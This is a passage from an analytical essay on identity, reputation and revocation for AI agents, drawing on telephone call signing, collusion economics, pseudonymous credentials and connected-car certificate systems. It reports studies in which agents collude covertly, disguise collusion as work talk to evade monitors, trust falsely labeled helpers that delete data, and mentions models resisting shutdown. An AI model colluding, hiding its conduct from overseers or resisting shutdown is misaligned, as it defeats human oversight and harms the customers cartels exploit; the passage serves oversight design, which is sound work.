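Suppose the Lisbon hotel has 100 honest reviews from different people's agents, with an average of 3.0 stars. The owner registers 88 agents, and each gives the hotel five stars. The average rises to

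(100 × 3.0 + 88 × 5)/188 ≈ 3.9

If the review site counts only one review per owner, the average rises to just 3.02. To do this, the site has to know which agents share an owner, but not who the owner is. It also needs an issuer that keeps the hotel owner from registering as 88 different people.

The right thing to count depends on the service. The travel company's 1,000 instances should share one vote if the company is reviewing hotels, but they need 1,000 bookings if they are working for 1,000 customers. Booking limits should therefore apply to each principal, and the hotel can enforce them only if the agent's credential shows which requests come from the same principal.

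Making names last longer doesn't prevent Sybil attacks by itself. A review site might ignore agents less than six months old, but a patient hotel owner could register 88 agents in January and use them to post fake reviews in July. The delay would still discourage some attackers, and building a believable history for each agent would cost money. At €20 per agent, the owner would spend €1,760, which might be more than a higher rating is worth to a small hotel but is very little for a large chain.

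### Signed telephone calls

American telephone companies already use signatures against impersonation on a huge scale. Scammers often falsify the number that appears on the recipient's screen, so that a call seems to come from a bank. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, telephone companies sign calls that travel over internet-based networks:

1. When a bank calls Ana, the bank's telephone company creates a short record with the bank's number, the telephone company's own name and an attestation level, which is A, B or C. The telephone company signs the record.
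2. The record travels with the call through any companies in between.
3. Ana's telephone company looks up the public key and checks the signature. It can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

Ana's telephone company learns from the attestation level how much the signing company claims to know. For level A, the signer must have put the call onto the network itself, know its customer, and have verified that the customer may use the number. For level B, it knows the customer but hasn't verified that they may use the number. Level C is for calls that it only passes on, such as calls from abroad, and for calls that don't qualify for A or B. The levels don't measure whether a call is honest, so a scammer who calls from their own number can qualify for level A.

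TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives figures from hundreds of telephone companies that use TransNexus software. Some robocalls (automated calls), such as appointment reminders, are legal and even welcome.

| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A call signed at level A is about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as one signed at level C, so the levels are informative, but many more calls are signed at level A. Multiplying the columns gives 0.54 robocalls at level A for every 100 calls received, 0.22 at level B and 0.62 at level C. About 39% of the signed robocalls were therefore signed at the highest level, A.

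The results look worse for calls that are definitely illegal. The US telephone regulator's proposal for stricter rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (FCC, 2026), cites an estimate that 48% of illegal calls have an A. The estimate comes from Numeracle, a caller identity company. It also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that falsely showed the numbers of 47 large banks, shops and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that used a falsified number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

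The signatures on these calls were valid, but the companies that signed them had vouched for something untrue. Lingo had simply accepted its customer's assurance about the numbers. Some companies lack the information to vouch accurately, for instance when a business gets its number from one telephone company and makes its calls through another. Others are dishonest. Smaller companies seem to be much more careless than large ones. According to figures from the data company TNS quoted in the notice, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025, while smaller carriers did so for 57%. In its 2026 robocall report, TNS says that an A has become a less reliable sign that a call is legitimate.

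Telephone companies also can't simply refuse unsigned calls, because only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026. That was the highest share since TransNexus began publishing these figures in April 2021. Hotels would have the same problem during the first years of an agent identity scheme. If nearly half of honest agents had no signature, a hotel that refused unsigned requests would lose a lot of business. If it accepted them, an impostor could get in by not signing.

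Americans still received about 4.25 billion robocalls in June 2026, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). There might have been more without signing, so this doesn't prove that signing has failed. Signatures also help investigators trace illegal calls, because each one identifies the company that signed the call. According to Keith's *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (2026), the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies from its database since January 2025. Removal is a serious penalty because other telephone companies aren't allowed to accept calls directly from companies outside the database.

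Like a telephone company, an agent's deployer would be vouching for customers who pay it. The hotel should therefore keep its own record of how often each deployer's agents cause trouble. If 2% of one company's "fully verified" agents make fraudulent bookings and 0.1% of another's do, the hotel has good reason to trust the first company's label less.

### When a proven name helps a deceiver

A signature can prove that a request comes from the holder of a particular name, but a hotel that receives the request usually wants to know whether to accept it. The hotel could learn whether to trust the agent from its past conduct, from someone who has inspected it, or from the request itself. A proven name helps the hotel find the agent's record and anyone who has inspected it, but can't replace either.

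Verified names can increase fraud if they replace a better check. Suppose impostors attempt 100 large bookings a month, and the hotel catches 80 by phoning the customer, so 20 succeed. The hotel then requires signatures, which stop 70 of the 100 attempts. If it also phones about the remaining 30, it should catch 24, and only six will succeed. But if it stops phoning about signed requests, all 30 will succeed, 50% more than before it required signatures. Signatures alone would reduce fraud only if they stopped more than 80 attempts.

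The FCC notice warns of a similar effect with telephone calls, where improper attestations may lend "false legitimacy to bad actors". People who ignore a call from an unknown number may answer one marked as verified. Criminals who sign malware benefit in the same way when the signature gets it past other checks.

AI agents also rely too much on names. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators, which are agents that assign work to other agents. Each orchestrator had four helpers, one of which had a risky goal. It usually saw a label for each helper, sometimes a false one, such as whether the helper's model came from the same family as its own. When the researchers swapped the family labels, the orchestrators obtained the risky helper's response nearly three times as often. In one run, a user wanted to free up disk space. The orchestrator let a helper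 falsely labeled "same family" run a program that deleted every cache directory, and had another helper check the program only afterwards.

Signed labels would have prevented the swap, but they wouldn't have made the orchestrators better at weighing evidence. On average, the orchestrators acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another helper contradicted it. When they had to consult all four helpers, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. An orchestrator would presumably place the same misguided trust in a hijacked helper with a genuine label, and would have even less reason to doubt it.

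Hiding the labels from the orchestrator helped most consistently of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried. A company can do this and still keep a full record of which agent did what. The travel company's software could log which comparison agent supplied each hotel price, and use that agent's credential to decide what it may access, without showing the agent's name to the instance that chooses Ana's hotel. The instance would then have to judge the offer by its price and cancellation terms.

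## Does a lasting name encourage good conduct or collusion?

A lasting name helps both honest traders and colluders recognise past partners. Economists model honest trade and cartels with the same game, which they use to work out when recognition is enough to keep the players cooperating.

### The repeated game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what one player earns.

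| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If they play only once, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred 3.

Players who may meet again have more to lose. Let δ be the chance that there will be another round, and let q be the chance that others recognise a defector afterwards. Suppose everyone cooperates with players they don't recognise as defectors, and never again cooperates with a defector they do recognise. A player who always cooperates can then expect

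R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A player who defects once gets T immediately. With probability q, it gets only P in every later round. With probability 1 − q, nobody recognises it and it goes back to earning R. In total it can expect

T + δ[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − δ)

Cooperation holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

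The left side is the future loss from defecting and the right side is the immediate gain. With the payoffs in the table, R − P and T − R are both 2, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If others always recognise a defector (q = 1), δ must be at least 0.5, which means the players meet at least twice on average. If others recognise a defector only a quarter of the time (q = 0.25), δ must be at least 0.8, or at least five meetings on average.

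Suppose the players are the hotel and the travel company's agent, with a 70% chance of dealing with each other again. Cooperating means honouring a booking, and defecting means cheating on it. If the agent can usually come back under another name, so that q is 0.25, it does better by cheating, but if it has a provable, lasting name and q is 1, it does better by being honest.

The players could also be two hotels. Cooperating then means charging €200 for a room that would cost €150 under competition, and defecting means undercutting the other hotel. The same inequality applies, so at δ = 0.7 the lasting name that made the agent honest also sustains the cartel. But here the victim is Ana, who isn't a player and can't punish either hotel.

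Bigger cartels are harder to sustain. If n hotels share a profit equally, an undercutter can take all of it for one round, and competition then reduces everyone's profit to zero, the condition becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + q). With ten hotels and perfect recognition (q = 1), δ must be at least 0.9. If a cartel doesn't know who cheated, it can still punish the cheater by having every member cut prices, but this also hurts the loyal members.

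Lasting names matter less to agents that deal with each other constantly. If two pricing agents adjust their prices every few minutes, δ might be 0.99, and the two-player condition then requires a q of only about 0.01. Hiding their names would hardly disrupt a cartel unless it made recognition almost impossible. Lasting names matter most to agents that meet rarely, such as a traveller's agent and a hotel's agent in a city the traveller visits once a year.

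### Cheap names

An agent that can freely change its name can choose its own q. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how this affects a large community. In their model, players are paired at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma, and anyone can look up what a name has done before. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

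If names are permanent, almost everyone can cooperate almost all the time. But a player who can change names freely can cheat and return as a newcomer. The community can still discourage cheating if established players take advantage of newcomers at first, because a cheat who starts again then has to go through that treatment again. Honest newcomers are treated the same way, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

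The dues reduce the average payoff by a fraction α/(2 − α) of the payoff under full cooperation. The loss is about 5% if players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1) and about 14% if they stay for four (α = 0.25). Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Short-lived agents would therefore lose the most from distrust of newcomers, which is another reason to let them inherit a record from a lasting parent.

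An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poor, honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary certifies one pseudonym per person for each community without seeing the pseudonym, much as someone could sign a paper inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Nobody learns who the holder is, but a cheat can't get a second pseudonym. For agents, the intermediary would have to certify only one pseudonym per principal to prevent Sybil attacks.

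Permanent pseudonyms would suit a cartel. Ten hotels with one pseudonym each could reward and punish one another for years without revealing their legal names. Pseudonyms may protect their holders' privacy, but they hinder collusion only if they change.

Reputation can also distort the record it depends on. Friedman and Resnick describe an eBay buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than the item had cost and a request not to leave a negative comment. eBay's founder had to urge users to give negative feedback when it was deserved, apparently because they feared receiving it in return. Agents that rate each other under lasting names might likewise learn to exchange good ratings.

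### An address for sanctions

An agent with a bad reputation loses future business, but a court or regulator may want to impose a penalty directly. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that this requires a stable identity to which the sanction can be applied. They compare agents to ships. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can seize the ship itself and sell it. Similarly, if an agent pays its own server costs and has outlived its owner, a court could seize the agent's funds or cancel its registration.

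Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent could escape sanctions more easily than a ship. People can't easily change their bodies or everyone they know, but a sanctioned agent might copy itself and get new credentials. They want institutions to recreate this "identity friction", for example by requiring deposits that agents forfeit for misconduct and keeping permanent records of which agent created which.

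They sketch one system that punishes only the agent that did the harm and another that also holds its network responsible. Under the second, the agent's supervisors may lose some of their capacity, its peers may go on probation, and its descendants may face extra scrutiny. This makes copying itself a poor way for an agent to escape punishment, but it might also encourage agents to cover up for one another, because an agent that expects probation if a peer's fraud comes to light has a reason not to report it.

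In the first system, other agents would also have to refuse service to a sanctioned agent or risk sanctions themselves. This would strongly deter fraud, but a cartel would want to use the same punishment against a hotel that undercuts it.

### Does revocation deter an agent with 999 other copies?

Revocation deters an operator only if the operator would lose enough from it. Suppose a fraud earns €2,000, and the hotel traces half of such frauds to the right identity. To deter the operator, revocation must then cost it more than €4,000. Replacing a revoked instance costs a few cents, but if the hotel revokes the parent identity, which has earned the right to book without a deposit, the operator might lose €10,000 of business. Revocation can therefore deter an operator even if its instances are disposable, as long as it reaches something the operator can't cheaply replace.

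It is much less clear that revocation would deter the agent. An instance whose goal any other copy can finish loses little when its own credential stops working. Barring every copy from the hotel would do more to block that goal. Revoking one credential would matter to the instance only if it cared about its own survival. In some laboratory tests, models have acted to prevent their own shutdown or replacement. But in those tests the whole model was under threat, so they provide little evidence about the loss of one credential among a thousand. An agent that did care about its survival would be easier to deter, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

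Models do respond to smaller penalties. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) had one model message an accomplice and then decide whether to join in taking points from a victim. Each could keep 40 points by doing nothing, or get 80 if both joined in. In some games a third model, the "cop", read the message and could fine the sender up to 35 points. Without a cop, the models almost always proposed the theft openly. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly switched to hints, while GPT-5.1 more often gave up the theft.

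Theft remained profitable after the fine (80 − 35 = 45), so this was a weak test of deterrence. It does show that a penalty may lead an agent to hide its misconduct rather than stop. In 81–99% of their written reasoning, the cops identified the hints as attempts to collude, but they tended to impose smaller fines because the senders could deny it.

### Finding a partner without an issued name

Colluders first have to find each other, and the main experiment by Kaushik and colleagues tested whether agents can do this in public. They put three, five or seven agents in a chat channel to work on a payment system for an invented company. Two were "schemers", told to find any others who shared their role. Neither knew who the other was or whether another schemer existed. The agents posted messages for up to 15 rounds, and each schemer could privately name one suspected partner. The schemers succeeded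 if they named each other.

The researchers ran 30 trials for each model and group size. In half the conditions they also advised the schemers to use hints that would pass as ordinary work talk.

| Success rate | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no advice | 70.0% | 43.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no advice | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, no advice | 0% | 0% | 0% |
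| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with advice | 93.3% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with advice | 90.0% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.1, with advice | 43.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Claude seems to have failed without advice because it was cautious, since it often mentioned the risk of detection in its private notes. With advice, it did about as well as Gemini.

The ordinary agents never reported anyone, although they were instructed to flag suspicious behaviour. AI monitors did somewhat better, catching 17–45% of the successful pairs in Gemini's games without advice when set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary agents. Describing the schemers' usual strategies to the monitors raised this to 27–54%.

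These agents had instructions to look for partners, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would do so unprompted. It does show that withholding official identities won't stop agents from recognising each other, because a label next to each message was enough. In the July 2026 attack, about 1,200 instances coordinated under names they had chosen themselves.

Lasting names could still help colluders after they have found each other. Two agents that find each other by exchanging hints on Monday could recognise each other by name on Tuesday, without exchanging more hints that a monitor might notice. If the company changes their names for every job, they have to risk exchanging hints each time.

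### Did they actually collude?

Agents may also talk about colluding without doing it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both talk and action in three cooperative tasks: running a hospital, assigning software jobs and scheduling meetings. Each task has a scoring formula, so the researchers could calculate an agent's regret, which is how much better it could have done by changing only its own choice. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of those inside.

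For example, if two suspected agents fell short of their best possible scores by 1 point on average, and the other four by 4 points, the coalition's advantage is 3 points. Another model separately rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

In the main test, the researchers gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude, and compared the results with the same task without the channel. The coalition's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence that the channel had an effect, because if it had none and each model was equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time.

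The private channel raised the average rating for collusive talk by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's average advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. An overseer who read only the messages might therefore punish agents that had taken nothing from anyone.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of 19 models. The colluders' success also depended on what they controlled. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments.

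Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows which agents might be colluding. A company with 1,000 instances has 499,500 possible pairs, and testing them all with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce almost 25,000 false alarms. The company could narrow the search to pairs that repeatedly work together and do unusually well, but only if it can recognise the same agents from one job to the next.

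### Danish concrete

Human markets offer evidence of what happens when competitors can see more of one another's conduct. Danish firms selling ready-mixed concrete had public list prices but gave customers large, confidential discounts. In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged, hoping that buyers would use the figures to find better deals.

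Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that the average price of the two published grades instead rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. The authority published its first figures in April, and prices around the city of Aarhus rose by 20–25% between April and July. Early in the period, the four plants there charged prices that differed from their average by as much as 30%, but by the end the difference was only 2–4%.

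Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering, but concrete production was still below its 1991 level and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages were flat and cement had become cheaper. The researchers think the published figures let each firm see when a rival was giving secret discounts, which made undercutting less attractive.

The study had no prices from before the authority began publishing them, or from regions where it didn't, so other causes can't be ruled out. But two large plants about 2 km apart raised their prices together by 25% within months, and it is hard to think of a better explanation than publication. The authority stopped publishing the figures in 1996.

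The firms already knew one another's names before the authority's figures showed what each firm had done. Likewise, giving every pricing agent a lasting name might do little by itself to help a cartel. The danger would come from a public record of each agent's deals, which an honest customer would also want from a reputation system.

### Spectrum auctions

The FCC auctions many radio licences at once to telephone companies, over many rounds. Until 2008, bidders could see who had made every bid, and some used this to warn rivals off. Cramton and Schwartz (2002), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, found that only a small fraction of bidders in one auction commonly made retaliatory bids or hid messages in the digits of their bids. Those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it.

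*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes how retaliation could work. In a 2006 auction, T-Mobile had held the highest bid for Hawaii for many rounds when a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. T-Mobile immediately retook Hawaii and also outbid Cavalier for Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile had never bid before. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

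In 2008 the FCC hid bidders' identities until the auction was over. Bajari and Yeo searched both auctions for bids that looked like retaliation, using several definitions of retaliation. The last row is calculated from their figures.

| | 2006, names visible | 2008, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bids placed | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Apparent cases of retaliation, broadest definition | 317 | 275 |
| Apparent cases of retaliation, strictest definition | 38 | 17 |
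| Strictest definition, per 10,000 bids | 23.5 | 4.7 |

By the strictest definition, retaliation per bid fell by 80%. Bajari and Yeo warn that hidden names may not explain the whole drop, because the auctions also differed in other ways, including the licences for sale and the companies bidding. Some of the apparent retaliation may also have been coincidence, especially in 2008, when bidders couldn't see whom they were outbidding.

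The bidders were still recognisable with their names hidden. RCR Wireless (2008), a trade publication, asked "what anonymity?" and noted that observers were confidently describing a contest between Google and Verizon for the most valuable licences. Anyone who knows which companies can afford a $4.6 billion bid has only a few names to choose from. Pricing agents for ten Lisbon hotels would be at least as easy to tell apart, because a river-view room at a given address can belong to only one hotel.

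### Copies that want the same thing

The repeated game assumes that each player wants points only for itself. Copies of one agent may not need threats to cooperate, because they may all have the same goal. Suppose a player values each of the other player's points at w times one of its own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the player cooperates if w is at least 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the player cooperates if w is at least 1/4. A player with w above 2/3 will cooperate even with a stranger it never expects to meet again, whatever δ and q are.

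A serious objection to relying on hidden names is that agents with a shared aim could collude without knowing each other's names. If ten hotels use pricing agents built on the same model, and those agents care more about some shared aim than about their own hotels, changing their names every day won't make them compete. They might still need to know which other agents are copies, unless they are equally generous to everyone. But they could learn that from a label naming the model, without a lasting identifier for each agent.

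Experiments so far don't show models treating copies of themselves as reliable allies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game. Each round, each player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and splits equally. A player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so a selfish player should contribute nothing, but the pair earns the most if both contribute everything.

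The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and falsely told others that they were playing a copy of themselves. In the first study, when both models had instructions to serve the common good, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing a copy. When both had instructions to be selfish, it contributed 3.0 points more.

These effects weakened a lot when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models who their opponent was. The change of 3.0 points shrank to 0.1, and several other effects reversed. In a third study, four real copies of each model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when it was told the others were copies, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

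These models are old, and newer ones may recognise a common interest more readily. If they do, overseers will need identities more, because the owners of ten hotels may not know that their supposedly competing agents run on the same model. A regulator who could see which model each agent runs on could check whether prices rise when hotels switch to the same one, even if the agents never exchange a message.

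### Names that only overseers can see

The 2008 auction shows that an overseer can see identities that are hidden from competitors. In an earlier version of the plan, the FCC proposed to withhold certain bidders' identities until the auction closed (FTC 2006). The FCC could know who everyone was throughout, and the public could examine the bids afterwards. An agent platform could likewise show other agents a new pseudonym for each job while recording a lasting identifier in a log that only overseers can read.

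| Who can recognise an agent from one job to the next | Honest trade | Collusion between agents | Investigating collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Needs deposits or dues | Harder | Harder |
| Other agents only | Reputation works | Easier | Harder |
| Overseers only | Needs guarantees or ratings from the platform | Harder | Easier |
| Both | Reputation works | Easier | Easier |

A lasting identifier would let overseers combine weak evidence from different jobs. Suppose a monitor flags a colluding agent in 30% of jobs and an honest one in 5%. If the overseer acts only on agents flagged in at least three of ten jobs, it will catch 62% of the colluders and accuse about 1% of the honest agents. This assumes that the monitor's mistakes in different jobs are independent, which is optimistic, since it may repeatedly flag an honest agent that writes unusually.

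Better detection also makes penalties more effective. In the game at the start of this section, colluding earns each hotel 2 points more per round than competing. If a regulator catches the cartel in 5% of rounds, it must fine each hotel 40 points to remove that gain, but if it catches the cartel in 20% of rounds, a fine of 10 points is enough.

Honest agents are worse off when they can't recognise each other. Ana's agent, for example, would want to avoid a hotel that cheated her last year. The platform could replace names with ratings, such as "honours at least 98% of bookings", but each rating has to be coarse enough for several hotels to share. If only one hotel in Lisbon has a score of 98.73%, agents can identify it by that score.

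Hiding names is most practical when the agents all work on one company's platform, as in the chat experiment, or when they trade something standardised through a central exchange. It would be much harder in an open hotel market, because Ana has to know which hotel she is booking, and a rival's pricing agent can pose as a customer and see the same names and prices. A regulator could still collect the pricing agents' identities and records privately, but it couldn't stop the hotels from watching one another.

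## Who should be able to read, link and revoke an agent's identity?

A log that only overseers can read gives a lot of power to whoever counts as an overseer, but showing the identifier to everybody exposes the agent's user to tracking. Suppose Ana's agent presents the same identifier to a hotel, a pharmacy, a newspaper and a recruitment site. An investigator could follow the agent through all four, and so could an advertiser that buys their records. The advertiser would learn that somebody with a particular prescription is looking for a new job and will be in Lisbon in May.

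In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues compare this to how cookies track people across websites. Even if the ID contains nothing about Ana, other parties can note where it appears. Chan and colleagues expect businesses, political campaigns and governments to try to influence agents whose habits they know. Attackers could use the same information. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues warns that leaked activity logs would show which agents are worth attacking and which services they use often. For example, an attacker who learns that Ana's agent reads a certain travel blog every morning could plant an instruction there.

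Issuers gain power too. If most services require an ID, an issuer can shut Ana's agent out of them by refusing to renew its ID. Services might also rank users by the information in their IDs, and wrongly turn away people who resemble past fraudsters. The 2024 proposal warns that people may have to accept these risks, because agents without IDs could be at a severe disadvantage.

### Hiding most of the identity

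The simplest protection is a pairwise pseudonym, which is different for each service. Ana's agent can create one by keeping a secret number k and computing

pseudonym = H(k, service's name)

where H is a hash function. Without k, neither the hotel nor the pharmacy can work out the other's pseudonym. The agent also needs a separate signing key for each service, since a shared public key would identify it just as well as a shared name.

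The hotel and the pharmacy can still match their files by Ana's email address or payment card. Ana could also choose a new k after cheating the hotel and return as a stranger. An issuer can prevent this by assigning one k to each person, but the issuer can then compute all of Ana's pseudonyms.

Selective disclosure limits what each service learns about her. Suppose an issuer has checked Ana's name, date of birth and address, and the hotel only needs to know that somebody checked them:

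1. The issuer adds a different random number, called a salt, to each fact and hashes the result.
2. It signs the list of hashes and gives Ana's agent the list, the facts and the salts.
3. The agent sends the hotel the signed list, the fact "identity checked" and the salt for that fact.
4. The hotel hashes the fact with its salt, finds the result in the list and checks the issuer's signature.

The salts stop the hotel from discovering Ana's date of birth by hashing all 36,525 dates in the past century and looking for a match. But the signed list is a unique string, so two services that receive it can tell they are dealing with the same agent. To prevent this, the issuer can give the agent a batch of credentials with different salts, to use once each. The issuer could still recognise them if a service sent them back.

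Zero-knowledge proofs solve this last problem by letting someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a small example, Ana's agent proves that it knows a secret x for which 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The secret is 7, since 2⁷ is 128.

1. The agent picks a random number, say 4, and sends the hotel 2⁴ = 16.
2. The hotel replies with a random challenge, say 3.
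3. The agent computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when divided by 23, so it sends the remainder of 25 divided by 11, which is 3.
4. The hotel checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 8.

The hotel doesn't learn x, because the random number from step 1 hides it. An agent that didn't know x could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but it would have a 1 in 11 chance of guessing the hotel's challenge. Real systems use numbers so large that a correct guess is practically impossible.

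More elaborate proofs use the same idea for statements such as "I have a credential from this issuer, it confirms that somebody checked my identity, and the issuer hasn't revoked it". The hotel never sees the credential, and each proof looks new, so even the issuer can't recognise it. The proof can also include a fixed pseudonym for each service, so that Ana can't return to the same service posing as someone new.

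These proofs protect a thief's privacy as well as Ana's. If somebody uses her credential to book forty rooms, the investigator may find only a valid proof and a pseudonym that nobody can trace. A system that needs both privacy and tracing can split the information that links pseudonyms into two parts, each held by a different organisation. For example, if the linking number is 1101, one organisation could hold the random number 0110 and the other 1011. Comparing these digit by digit and writing 1 wherever they differ, an operation called XOR, gives 1101. Neither number reveals anything alone, so one corrupt employee can't track Ana.

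### How connected cars do it

The United States has a system of this kind for cars. Connected cars broadcast their speed and position up to ten times a second so that other cars can warn their drivers of a likely collision. Each message needs a signature to keep out fakes, but if a car always signed with the same key, anyone with a row of roadside receivers could track it. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the Security Credential Management System (SCMS), which carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) to solve this problem.

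Each car has at least 20 certificates that are valid for the same week and switches between them, for example every five minutes. An earlier version gave each certificate its own five-minute slot, so each car needed 105,120 certificates a year. More than 95% went unused because the average American commutes for less than an hour a day. Having 20 valid at once requires fewer certificates, but somebody who hacks one car can pose as 20 and fake a small traffic jam. The design relies on secure hardware to protect the keys.

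Several organisations share the work of issuing certificates:

1. A registration authority knows which car is asking. It turns the car's request into many separate ones and shuffles them with requests from other cars.
2. Two linkage authorities each supply an encrypted number for every certificate.
3. A certificate authority combines the two numbers with XOR, puts the result in the certificate and signs it. It doesn't know which car will get the certificate, or which certificates belong together.
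4. The certificate authority encrypts the certificate so that only the car can read it, and the registration authority passes it on.

The combined number is called a linkage value. To produce its share, each linkage authority starts with a secret seed for the car and hashes it once a week:

s(i) = H(s(i − 1))

It then uses each week's seed to compute a number for each of that week's 20 certificates. Anyone with one week's seed can compute the next week's seed but not the previous week's.

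Suppose a car keeps reporting that it is three metres to the left of its true position, setting off false warnings in oncoming cars. Those cars send reports to a misbehaviour authority, which must find out whether the reports concern the same car. It gets the encrypted numbers from the certificate authority and asks one linkage authority whether they belong to the same car. The linkage authority can answer just yes or no.

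If the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke a car's credentials, the registration authority puts the car on an internal blocklist without revealing which car it is. Both linkage authorities then hand over the car's seeds for the current week, and the misbehaviour authority publishes them. Every other car uses the seeds to compute the revoked car's linkage values from that week on, and ignores any message that carries one. These values don't cover earlier weeks, so the car's earlier journeys stay private.

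Publishing seeds also saves a lot of space. An entry takes about 40 bytes and covers every certificate the car has in store, which could be 3,120 over three years. Listing those individually, at 8 bytes each, would take about 25 KB. Brecht and colleagues only expect every car to have room for 10,000 entries, enough to revoke one car in 30,000 if 300 million take part. If the list outgrows a car's storage, the car has to select which entries to keep.

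Privacy depends on keeping the organisations separate. If one company ran both linkage authorities, or the certificate authority and one linkage authority, it could link any car's certificates. Brecht and colleagues therefore want the certificate and linkage authorities to limit how many requests they answer, and to keep logs for auditors.

According to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*, several commercial providers now issue certificates for cars on the road. Governance of these certificate systems seems less developed than the cryptography. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments*, a July 2025 report by an association for connected-car technology, found that North America had no common published policy for running them, while the European Union regulates its own system centrally. USDOT's *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*,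 a training course, lists the decision about which devices to revoke as a major challenge.

### What would change for agents

Revocation should be easier for agents than for cars. Brecht and colleagues note that cars wouldn't need revocation lists if they could fetch new certificates often, because the issuer could refuse to give any to a misbehaving car, but many cars rarely connect to the internet. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) reports that standards bodies wanted to revoke only a car's long-term credential and leave its pseudonym certificates valid. A car with a three-year supply of those certificates might keep sending false messages for three years. An agent that gets new pseudonyms every hour would run out within an hour of losing its long-term credential.

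Privacy is harder to protect with agents than with cars, because a hotel booking contains Ana's name, card number and the dates she will be away from home, while a car's safety message doesn't name its owner. Changing the agent's pseudonym can't hide her from a hotel where she is staying, but it would protect her much better while the agent is comparing prices or reading about an illness.

Agents should also have fewer pseudonyms at a time. Twenty valid pseudonyms are tolerable for a car, because other drivers mostly need to know whether something is in the next lane, but an agent with 20 could vote 20 times on a review site. One fixed pseudonym per service would suit agents better, even though it lets each service build up a history of the agent's activity there.

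Investigators need to trace an agent's past activity, which the car system deliberately prevents the public from doing. If Ana complains in March about bookings from December, seeds from March won't link those bookings. The linkage authorities could give the investigator the December seeds in confidence. That would expose everything the agent did from December on, including Ana's unrelated purchases, so someone like a judge should set the start and end dates. The authorities could enforce the end date by starting a new chain of seeds every month.

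It is also harder to tell when an agent has misbehaved than when a car has. A car can't be in two places at once, so other cars can often detect a false position. But an agent that books forty hotel rooms could be committing fraud or arranging a wedding. An agent system would therefore revoke more identities by mistake than a car system, or take longer to decide each case.

### Who should be in charge?

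| Who controls the identities | Who can hold them to account | How they could abuse the power |
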